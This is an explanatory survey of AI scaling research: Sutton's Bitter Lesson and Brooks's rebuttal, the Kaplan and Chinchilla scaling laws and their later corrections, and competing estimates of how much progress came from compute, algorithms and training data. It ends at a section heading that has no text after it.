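The best-known argument for relying on this growth is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that the cost of computation falls exponentially, but researchers mostly work as if the amount available to them will stay the same. On that assumption, building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. This helps at first, but over slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and the general methods that can use it, search and learning, overtake the hand-built system. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers like to see their own understanding of a problem succeed.

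He gives four main cases:

- **Chess.** Deep search beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game.
- **Go.** Search won again about twenty years later, together with learning from self-play.
- **Speech recognition.** Statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later went further in the same direction.
- **Computer vision.** Learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

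Sutton's cases are real, but he chose them knowing how they ended, and he leaves out general methods that had plenty of computation and still disappointed. An example would be the 11-billion-parameter network that Coates and colleagues trained in 2013.

The essay's advice to use general methods that benefit from more computation is about which algorithms to choose, though people often read it as saying that scale matters and algorithms don't. A faster computer would not have made MYCIN's diagnoses more accurate. Researchers first had to find methods that improve with more computation, such as the Transformer.

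Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" objects to AI systems that get their knowledge from people writing it by hand, not to symbolic AI as such. Deep Blue, one of its examples of successful search, was symbolic in both structure and operation. By Sutton's standard, a program that searches for its own rules and finds better ones when it has more computing time would be acceptable.

### Brooks's reply

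The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that these systems still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. People designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture, and Brooks thought that making a network learn this from examples would multiply the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. People also design the training procedure and assemble and label the data. He gave the example of a network that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person knows that stop signs are red, and Brooks argued that using a huge labelled dataset to teach a network to recognise red in any light is just another way of building that knowledge in.

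Sutton's essay partly concedes the point about convolution, since it lists convolution among the few things that modern vision systems still build in. But in 2020 Google researchers showed that even convolution was optional, when a Transformer without convolutional layers matched the best convolutional networks. This supports Sutton's argument, though the Transformer first had to train on as many as 300 million pictures, which supports Brooks's. Brooks's point about labels is weaker for language models, because ordinary text already contains the next word, which serves as the label.

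He also objected to the cost. Training was becoming too expensive for university departments, and some computer architects were reporting that the time for a single chip's performance to double had stretched from one year towards twenty. The worry about slowing chips looks exaggerated for AI chips. Epoch AI finds that their performance per dollar has grown 49 per cent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years.

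Brooks was right about the cost, though. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and Epoch AI now puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49, the yearly growth in compute per dollar, gives about 5.2, which is close to the yearly growth in compute, although the figures cover slightly different periods. Most of the extra compute therefore came from spending more money. Sutton's argument rests on computation getting cheaper, which contributed less, and no company can raise its spending 3.5-fold every year indefinitely.

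### Ten times the compute, 11 per cent off the loss

Sutton gave no formula for how much a method improves with computation. In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published one for language models. They trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found a separate power law for each of the three parts of scale, which holds when the other two are not holding the model back. The one for compute is

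L = (C_c/C)^0.050,

where L is the loss, C the training compute and C_c a constant.

| What increases tenfold | Exponent | Effect on loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16 per cent lower |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 20 per cent lower |
| Compute, divided in the best way | 0.050 | 11 per cent lower |

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.891. A loss of 3.0 would fall to about 2.67, which raises the typical probability the model assigns to the right token from 5 per cent to 6.9 per cent. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

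These percentages apply to the whole loss, because the formula has no floor. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the formula must eventually fail, since nobody can predict text perfectly, but they saw no sign of the curve flattening. Later formulas include a floor and describe only the reducible loss, the part above it. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives an exponent of 0.178 for that part, so ten times the compute removes about a third of it. With a floor of 1.82, a loss of 3.0 would fall to 2.60, close to the older formula's 2.67. The two formulas disagree more as the loss approaches the floor.

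Kaplan and colleagues also found that a Transformer's shape mattered little. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The choice of architecture mattered more, since LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as Transformers did but fell behind on later ones.

The most influential result was a recommendation for how to spend a compute budget. Larger models learned more from each token, so Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model much bigger and ending training long before it stopped improving. With ten times the compute, the model should have about 5.4 times as many parameters but train on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Most of the extra tokens could go into larger batches, so the number of training steps would rise by only about 7 per cent. By this estimate, a laboratory with ten times as many chips could use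 nearly all of them without waiting much longer for training to finish.

### GPT-3 and examples in the prompt

OpenAI followed this advice with GPT-3 later in 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest model in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, but was trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter.

GPT-3 became famous for few-shot learning. A user writes a few solved examples of a task, then an unsolved one, and the model continues the text without any change to its parameters. Earlier language models usually needed further training on thousands of labelled examples for each task.

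*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) lists some of GPT-3's scores. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people had typed into Google, GPT-3 got 14.6 per cent right with no examples and 29.9 per cent with 64. The examples helped less on TriviaQA, raising the score from 64.3 to 71.2 per cent. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, it scored 43.9 per cent with five examples, while random guessing would score 25 per cent.

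The cognitive scientists had said that networks need many examples of each task. After GPT-3 that was no longer true in general, but the examples in its prompt probably didn't teach it much. Sixty-four questions and answers hardly ever contain the answer to the next question, though they can show the kind of answer the user wants, such as a short name or date. The facts must have come from pretraining. Lake and colleagues had asked for something similar, a machine that brings rich prior knowledge to a new task, but GPT-3's knowledge came from an enormous amount of text and not from built-in structure.

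Training on a specific task still helped a lot. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, GPT-3 scored 60.5 per cent without examples, while the best system trained for the task scored 91.4 per cent. On Natural Questions, the best system that could look things up scored 54.4 per cent.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

Other laboratories trained very large models on roughly 300 billion tokens each. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters to test whether this was the best use of the compute.

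"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) used three methods to estimate the best model size for a given amount of compute. One method trained models of different sizes with the same compute and plotted their final losses. Small models had too few parameters and large ones saw too little text, so the loss was lowest somewhere in the middle. Across nine compute budgets, the best size grew as C^0.49 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.51, where C is the compute. With ten times the compute, both should grow about threefold.

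Another method fitted a single formula to all the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its conclusion with Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of Gopher, trained on more than four times as much text. The penalties below use the paper's unrounded fit.

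| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.053 | 0.085 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.221 | 0.142 |
| Both penalties together | 0.274 | 0.227 |

Gopher's limited data added four times as much to its predicted loss as its limited size did, so training a smaller model on more tokens with the same compute lowered it. With the irreducible loss E included, the predicted totals are about 1.97 for Gopher and 1.92 for Chinchilla, the smaller model.

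Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, compared with 60.0 per cent for Gopher. Professional-level forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4 per cent by June 2023. Chinchilla also needs less compute to run than Gopher, since each token passes through a quarter as many parameters.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla's training also used a better optimiser, the part of the training software that turns gradients into parameter changes, and kept a more precise copy of the parameters. Together, these changes clearly helped in a smaller test. However, in a more closely matched experiment with 10^21 FLOP, a model with 2.8 billion parameters beat one with 4.7 billion, the size Kaplan and colleagues would have recommended.

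By the same estimates, a model of GPT-3's size should train on 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times as many as GPT-3 did. The advice to train on more text soon raised the question of whether there would be enough.

### How the first law went wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. This rate normally shrinks during training so that the model can settle. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so when they stopped a run early, its learning rate was still too high and its results were worse than they would have been with a schedule matched to its length.

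Porian, Wortsman and colleagues found in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) that this explained very little. They used more than 900 training runs to reproduce the original result and then correct one suspected mistake at a time. The table gives the exponent for how fast the best model size grows with compute on one of their two datasets.

| Setup | Exponent |
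|---|---|
| Original method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Also counting the last layer's arithmetic | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each size instead of matching the schedule | 0.50 |

Kaplan and colleagues' own figure was 0.88 before they adjusted it for batch size, and 0.73 afterwards.

The last layer turns the network's output into a probability for each of about 50,000 possible tokens. Leaving it out of the count of arithmetic makes little difference for a large model, but in the smallest models it omitted about 90 per cent of the total. Kaplan and colleagues' warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted 1.57 billion tokens, which was more than some of the small models needed for their entire training. These models had to process extra text to get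 through it, so it looked as if small models needed a lot of data and larger ones needed hardly any more. The original batch size was also too large for small models, which got only a few hundred updates.

Pearce and Song put more weight on a related counting problem. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding parameters, the table that gives each token its list of numbers, out of their count. In a network with 10 million other parameters, that table can have just as many. Pearce and Song trained five very small models and analysed the same runs both ways. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

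The two explanations overlap, since both involve parts of the network that grow with the vocabulary and matter less in big models. Either way, errors that would have been negligible in a large model distorted the results for small ones, and extrapolating the fitted line extended the distortion to models a hundred times larger. Banko and Brill's million-word comparisons had been misleading for a similar reason. The 2020 mistake was far more expensive because laboratories used the law to decide how to spend millions of dollars.

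### The 2024 replication

Hoffmann and colleagues' paper also had a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from one of the original paper's graphs by reading the positions and colours of the dots. The published formula fitted these points badly. It also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20 and Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods supported about 20.

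There were two causes. The fitting software had stopped before it found the best constants, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The early stop also explained the suspiciously narrow margin of error, which would have required about 600,000 training runs.

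Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these constants, the formula predicts losses of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla's penalties become 0.081 for size and 0.075 for data. With compute fixed, adding 1 per cent to the parameters means using about 1 per cent fewer tokens, so the best split is where α times the size penalty equals β times the data penalty. For Chinchilla, both products are 0.028. The correction therefore confirmed the advice of about 20 tokens per parameter and removed the one result that conflicted with it.

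Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the Kaplan and Chinchilla versions. On one large set of runs, its error in predicting the loss of larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, though it was hardly more accurate on the most distant extrapolations. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) warns against fitting a law to runs that all have the same ratio of tokens to parameters. In such runs the size and data penalties shrink together, so the fit can't separate their effects. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that there is no accepted explanation of why the loss follows a power law.

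### What a prediction of loss leaves out

A scaling law predicts the average loss over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any particular ability. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every kind of text they compared, yet it scored lower in four of the 57 MMLU subjects: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Some of these tests have only about 100 questions, so part of the difference may be chance. But both models scored between 32 and 43 per cent on all four, so they were still not far above guessing despite large improvements in loss.

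Abilities can also appear more suddenly than the loss changes. If an answer has ten tokens and all of them must be right, a model that gets each token right with a probability of 0.5 gives the whole answer correctly about once in a thousand tries. At 0.8 it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and at 0.95, 60 per cent. OpenAI saw this kind of jump in arithmetic. GPT-3 almost always added two-digit numbers correctly, while a version with 13 billion parameters did so only about half the time. To predict this from the two models' losses, a forecaster would also have needed to know how loss relates to addition.

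The other limit, which matters more for the dispute about scale and algorithms, is that a scaling law's constants are specific to the training method, type of network and type of text. Gopher used only about 1.6 times as much compute as GPT-3 and the same number of tokens, but it scored 16 points higher on MMLU. Better training text is a likely reason, and a formula fitted to GPT-3's training setup would not have accounted for it.

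The constants in a scaling law depend on the method, and Hoffmann and colleagues encouraged researchers to look for methods with larger exponents. If α and β were both 0.5, ten times the compute would remove 44 per cent of the reducible loss instead of about a third. The gain from such a method would depend on scale.

Chinchilla is hard to classify as a gain from scale or from algorithms. It had the same basic design as Gopher and used about the same compute, so its improvement didn't come from more compute. Researchers who measure algorithmic progress usually count it as an algorithmic gain, even though the main change was to train a smaller network on more text.

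## How much compute, algorithms and data each contributed, 2012–2026

Since 2020, researchers have tried to measure how much of AI's progress came from compute and how much from better algorithms or data. Their estimates of the annual improvement in methods range from about 1.6-fold to 10-fold, largely because they measure different things.

### Retraining AlexNet's successors

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a level of performance and compare how much compute each new method needs to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet as their target. Their copy of AlexNet had the right category among its five best guesses for 79.1 per cent of the images. They trained later networks, mostly from public code, and noted the point in training when each one matched that accuracy. They calculated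 the compute by multiplying the arithmetic per image by the number of images and the number of passes through them.

Training AlexNet in 2012 took 90 passes through the training data. EfficientNet, from 2019, matched its accuracy in 4 passes with half as much arithmetic in each, so the total fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, the original rate of Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times as efficient. GoogLeNet needed an eleventh of AlexNet's passes but did more than twice as much arithmetic in each, so its total was lower by a factor of 4.3.

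The figure of 44 depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet had already reached 78.8 per cent after 62 passes, and if its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30. The measured rate of progress also depends on the target accuracy. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), which counted only the network's first guess, estimated that the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60 per cent accuracy and every 0.67 months for 88 per cent.

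This approach also misses the work that first made a level of performance possible. AlexNet is the baseline, so it gets a gain of 1, although earlier methods might have needed vastly more compute to do as well. Hernandez and Brown think these uncounted gains are probably larger than the ones they measured. They also found faster progress in translation, where the 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 recurrent system with 61 times less compute.

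### Fitting a trend to 231 language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, relied on statistics instead of retraining. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and a standard collection of annotated text called the Penn Treebank. They then took the Chinchilla formula and replaced its parameters (N) and training tokens (D) with "effective" amounts that grow over time:

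N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)).

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates of progress. If b were 0.5, each training token would be worth as much as 1.65 tokens a year earlier. The software estimates the rates that best fit the recorded losses. Compute is roughly 6ND, so the rate for compute is a + b.

By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This means algorithms became 2.7 times as efficient each year (interval 1.8 to 6.3).

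Extrapolating from such rates, Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Training compute itself grew about a million-fold. Because the two factors multiply, their shares can be compared using base-10 logarithms, which are 4.3 and 6. Better methods therefore account for 42 per cent of the total and compute for 58 per cent. But their data include no gain of even 10,000-fold. Ho and colleagues also warn that recent methods may do little for very small models, in which case nobody could match one of 2014's models with 22,000 times less compute.

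### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

They also used Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint gain, to divide the improvement in the models' predictions among its causes. The method adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes.

SAT solvers from 1999 and 2019 show how credit can be divided between hardware and algorithms. New hardware alone added 27 solved formulas, new solvers alone added 41, and the two together added 138. Hardware therefore contributes 27 if it is counted first and 97 (138 − 41) if it is counted second, an average of 62. The solvers contribute 41 or 111, an average of 76. That gives hardware 45 per cent of the credit and the solvers 55 per cent. Averaging splits the 70 formulas that needed both improvements equally, which is a convention rather than a measurement.

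Ho and colleagues applied the method to pairs of language models. The table combines their figures for parameters and data.

| Models compared | More parameters and data | More efficient use of them |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59.2% | 40.8% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81.0% | 18.9% |
| LSTM (2016) to Gopher | 85.5% | 14.5% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 95.0% | 4.9% |

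Scale accounts for an estimated 60 to 95 per cent of the progress, and algorithms for 5 to 40 per cent. The algorithms' share also includes gains from better training text, because the method can't separate those from gains made by learning more from the same text.

Some of the variation in the table comes from the method's assumptions. It assumes that efficiency improves at a steady rate, so two models published a year apart can differ in efficiency by a factor of only about 2.7, however much their compute differs. For models close in time but far apart in size, such as the 2018 Transformer and GPT-2, the method therefore attributes most of the improvement to scale.

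### Whitfill's objection

The formula also assumes that all laboratories are equally good in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that they aren't, and that they choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how well their methods work in smaller experiments.

If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the formula attributes too much of their low losses to data, and algorithmic progress looks slower than it was. If laboratories with better methods use less data because they are already ahead, data looks less useful than it is. The formula then attributes too much of the improvement to the passing of time, and algorithmic progress looks faster than it was. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 per cent a year appeared as 16.5 per cent in the first case and 93 per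 cent in the second, with a moderately strong correlation between methods and data in each.

It is unclear which case is closer to reality. Whitfill's evidence for an overestimate is that the exponent for data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly effect divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small could make the rate nine times too high. Efficiency would then improve by about 12 per cent a year, rather than by a factor of 2.7.

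Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate. One reason to doubt it is that Ho and colleagues' preferred formula has no floor for the loss. Omitting the floor makes the exponents smaller, as comparing Kaplan's formula with Chinchilla's shows, but it should also shrink the yearly effect. Ho and colleagues say that including a floor makes no practical difference to their halving time. The general objection still holds, and it applies to nearly every estimate based on published models.

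### Removing one improvement at a time

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose both the method and the compute. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one feature at a time, usually with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Modern feature | Gain over the alternative |
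|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each step inside a layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter, instead of simpler gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions instead of the original Transformer's method | 1.44 |
| A newer function inside each unit (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| A newer learning-rate schedule | less than 1.05 |

Multiplying such gains together overstates their combined effect. Four features separated the modern network from a version resembling the Transformers of 2017. Their separate gains multiplied to 3.55, but the fitted curves for the two networks gave a combined gain of only 1.33. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern network with an LSTM, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

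They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would probably run worse than the original Model T, because the rest of it was designed for a different engine. Such a test makes the new engine look more important than it was.

Even with generous allowances for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, the total came to about 76, compared with Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000.

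### How the gain reaches 3,360

To look for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with up to 29 million, and fitted a scaling law to each:

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^−0.067

L is the loss and C is the training compute. The Transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as compute increases. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a Transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. Its compute-equivalent gain therefore grows as C^0.28, or by a factor of about 1.9 for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. This fits the measured gains of 7.9 and 29 at two levels of loss, since the LSTM needs about 100 times as much compute to reach the lower loss as the higher one.

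Most other improvements had nearly the same effect at every size tested. The 2017-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093. The exception was the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size to Chinchilla's. This gain also depends on scale, because the older advice gets further from the best split between parameters and data as scale increases.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023.

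| Change | Gain | Base-10 logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's advice on size | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

(The rounded gains multiply to slightly more than 3,360.) On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total gain. The last group of improvements accounts for the other 12 per cent, but without it a laboratory would need 2.6 times as much compute.

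On this account, methods improved by a factor of about 2.1 a year between 2012 and 2023, but much less for small models. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

### A long extrapolation from tiny models

The total of 3,360 is far less certain than the experiments behind it. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, or roughly 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND formula. The extrapolation extends to more than 100,000 times that much compute. If the curves still match the measurements at 10^16 FLOP, the total falls to 485 when the difference between the two exponents is 25 per cent smaller, and rises to 35,860 when it is 25 per cent larger. A cruder way of making the same change gives totals from 17 to 2.16 million.

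The estimate has also changed between versions of the paper. A draft discussed in an Epoch AI newsletter essay in February 2026 gave a gain of more than 20,000 at 10^23 FLOP. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML that year gave 6,930 for 2012 to 2023, and the revised paper gives 3,360. The scale-dependent share stayed close to 90 per cent in both later versions.

The true gain could be lower or higher. Researchers have spent years learning to tune large Transformers but have published little about tuning large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and Transformers have a bigger advantage on long texts. The factor of 3.7 depends on Chinchilla's original constants, which other researchers later corrected, and on the assumption that developers followed Kaplan's advice.

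We can therefore conclude little from the fact that 3,360 is within a factor of 6.5 of Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000, especially since their estimate covers 2014 to 2023. The experiments do give good evidence that one of the field's most important algorithmic advances gave larger gains to people with more compute.

### The same models, 63 per cent or zero

When the gains from better algorithms vary with scale, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on what we compare new models with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using the same method but more compute each time.

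The gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, so a 1,000-fold gain becomes 1,630-fold after one year and about 2,660-fold after two. The gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold, so progress measured this way is zero. Both calculations are correct. The first measures how much more compute an LSTM would need to match the Transformers, which increases as the Transformers get bigger.

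Most estimates treat algorithmic progress as the improvement left after accounting for compute, much as economists estimate technological progress from the growth that capital and labour don't explain. The usual model is capability = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example of how estimates based on this model can go wrong. In the example, capability is really min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them.

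Suppose algorithm quality A is 1,000 and compute T is 10. Capability is 10 × 10 = 100, and dividing by compute gives an apparent algorithm quality of 10. If compute rises to 100, capability becomes 10,000 and the apparent quality becomes 100. The usual method would measure a tenfold improvement in algorithms, although A hasn't changed. If compute stayed at 10, raising A above 1,000 would make no difference. Real algorithms are less extreme, but the example shows why it could be badly wrong to forecast that algorithms would keep improving at the past rate without more compute.

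### Testing scale dependence directly

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted well-known improvements into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large training runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at any size. They put the Transformer in the first group, with a gain of 20 to 50 times, and rotary encoding in the second, with a gain of 1.7 times. They then tested some of these improvements in small versions of GPT-2.

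| Change | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which skips some comparisons between tokens | 0.52 | 0.96 |

A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient. Sanderson and colleagues interpret the last two rows as support for their classification, because these supposedly compute-dependent methods did better in the larger model. But neither reached a gain above 1, and the supposedly compute-independent changes became much less useful as the model grew. The larger model's figures are also inconsistent, since both kinds of attention ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's definition should mean a gain of at least 1. In any case,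 two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The two research groups also disagree about mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Sanderson and colleagues estimate the gain at a factor of 7 to 11. The lower figure is a reported training speed-up over a dense model with the same arithmetic per token. The higher figure is the ratio of GPU hours used to train two models of similar ability, 30.84 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 2.79 million for DeepSeek-V3. But these models came from different companies with different data and chips, and DeepSeek-V3 also had other improvements.

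Gundlach and colleagues reviewed several published comparisons and settled on a gain of at most twofold, which is the more cautious figure and probably the better one for the period up to 2023. They treat the gain as constant but note that it might depend on scale under newer recipes, which increase the number of experts as models grow. If it does, the imaginary company's progress against ordinary Transformers would no longer be exactly zero.

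If the most valuable methods look unpromising in small experiments, researchers need a lot of compute to find them as well as to use them. Henry Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, draws this conclusion in a guest essay, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). He also reports the researcher Tom Davidson's objection that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson answers that "small" experiments at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of the best chips, which may be enough to recognise a method that will work at scale.

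### Better data or better models?

None of these studies tested training data directly. In August 2025 Beren Millidge argued in a blog post, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, that they had left out the main cause. He noted that Alibaba's Qwen3 has practically the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributed nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and contains a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, while Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages.

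Millidge also compared companies' spending on expert-written examples to the era of expert systems. Specialists now write out examples of their reasoning for a network to imitate, instead of helping to write rules. The work of writing down knowledge has partly returned, although the resulting system isn't symbolic.

His post contained little measurement, but it proposed training old and new kinds of model on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han ran a larger version of this experiment in 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public recipe for building and training a model (GPT-2's for 2019) and one public dataset. Then they trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. Loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text, so they scored each model on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

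At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 from six years of better model recipes. On a log scale, data contributed about two-thirds of the combined gain. Neither improvement depended much on the other, since a simple sum of one effect for the dataset and one for the recipe explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores.

Patel and Han give several reasons why this might not hold for large models. A small network can store little knowledge, so it benefits a lot from carefully selected training text, while a large one may be able to train on mediocre text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same text dozens of times. Finally, experiments on small models can't measure the benefit of removing obstacles to scaling. Patel and Han's largest runs used about one fifty-millionth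 of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

The choice of test probably matters too. The 2019 dataset consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while builders of later datasets used software to select pages that improve a model's scores. Such pages may help a model answer multiple-choice questions more than they help it predict ordinary text. Gundlach and colleagues say that most older web datasets are within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, citing a larger study at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP.

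### Matching GPT-2 for $73

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's AI chips for a week. At $8 per chip-hour, that would have cost about $43,000. In early 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, trained a model called nanochat that matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training took three hours and cost $73, a roughly 600-fold drop in seven years.

Steven Byrnes suggested a rough breakdown in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*:

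| Source of the saving | Factor | Share in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Software that makes fuller use of the hardware | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
| All together | 600 | 100% |

The hardware factor follows from Epoch AI's estimate that computation per dollar improves by 30 per cent a year, which compounds to about 6.3-fold over seven years. The other three factors are guesses that multiply to the right total, and Byrnes says that he has no experience of training language models. If he is roughly right, learning algorithms in the narrow sense improved by only about 26 per cent a year. Everything except hardware improved 100-fold, or by a factor of 1.9 a year.

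Hans Gundlach analyzed a similar case in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026). In 2024 Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 for $672, while the original cost up to $50,000. Gundlach attributes a factor of about 10 to cheaper hardware and 3 to using fewer operations, which leaves a little over 2 for better use of the chips. His hardware factor is larger than Byrnes's although the period is shorter, partly because he compares the rental prices and top speeds of two particular chips instead of using a long-term trend.

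The factor of 3 is also uncertain, because OpenAI never said how many times GPT-2 went through its training text. Published guesses range from 12 to 100, and Gundlach used 10. He thinks this repetition explains some of what people credit to better data. If OpenAI had collected more text of the same kind and quality and trained on it only once, GPT-2 would have needed less compute to train. He suspects that, for a dataset of fixed size, better quality contributed a factor of only 2 to 4.

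Gundlach's main evidence comes from a public competition to train a small GPT-2-like model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The dataset and approximate model size are fixed, so competitors can improve only the training method and the software. From the entries, he estimates a gain of 1.6 a year since 2019, nearly all of it from doing less arithmetic. Some of the winning tricks probably work only for this task, and Keller Jordan, who founded the competition, expects that some won't carry over to larger models.

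### Why some estimates are several times higher

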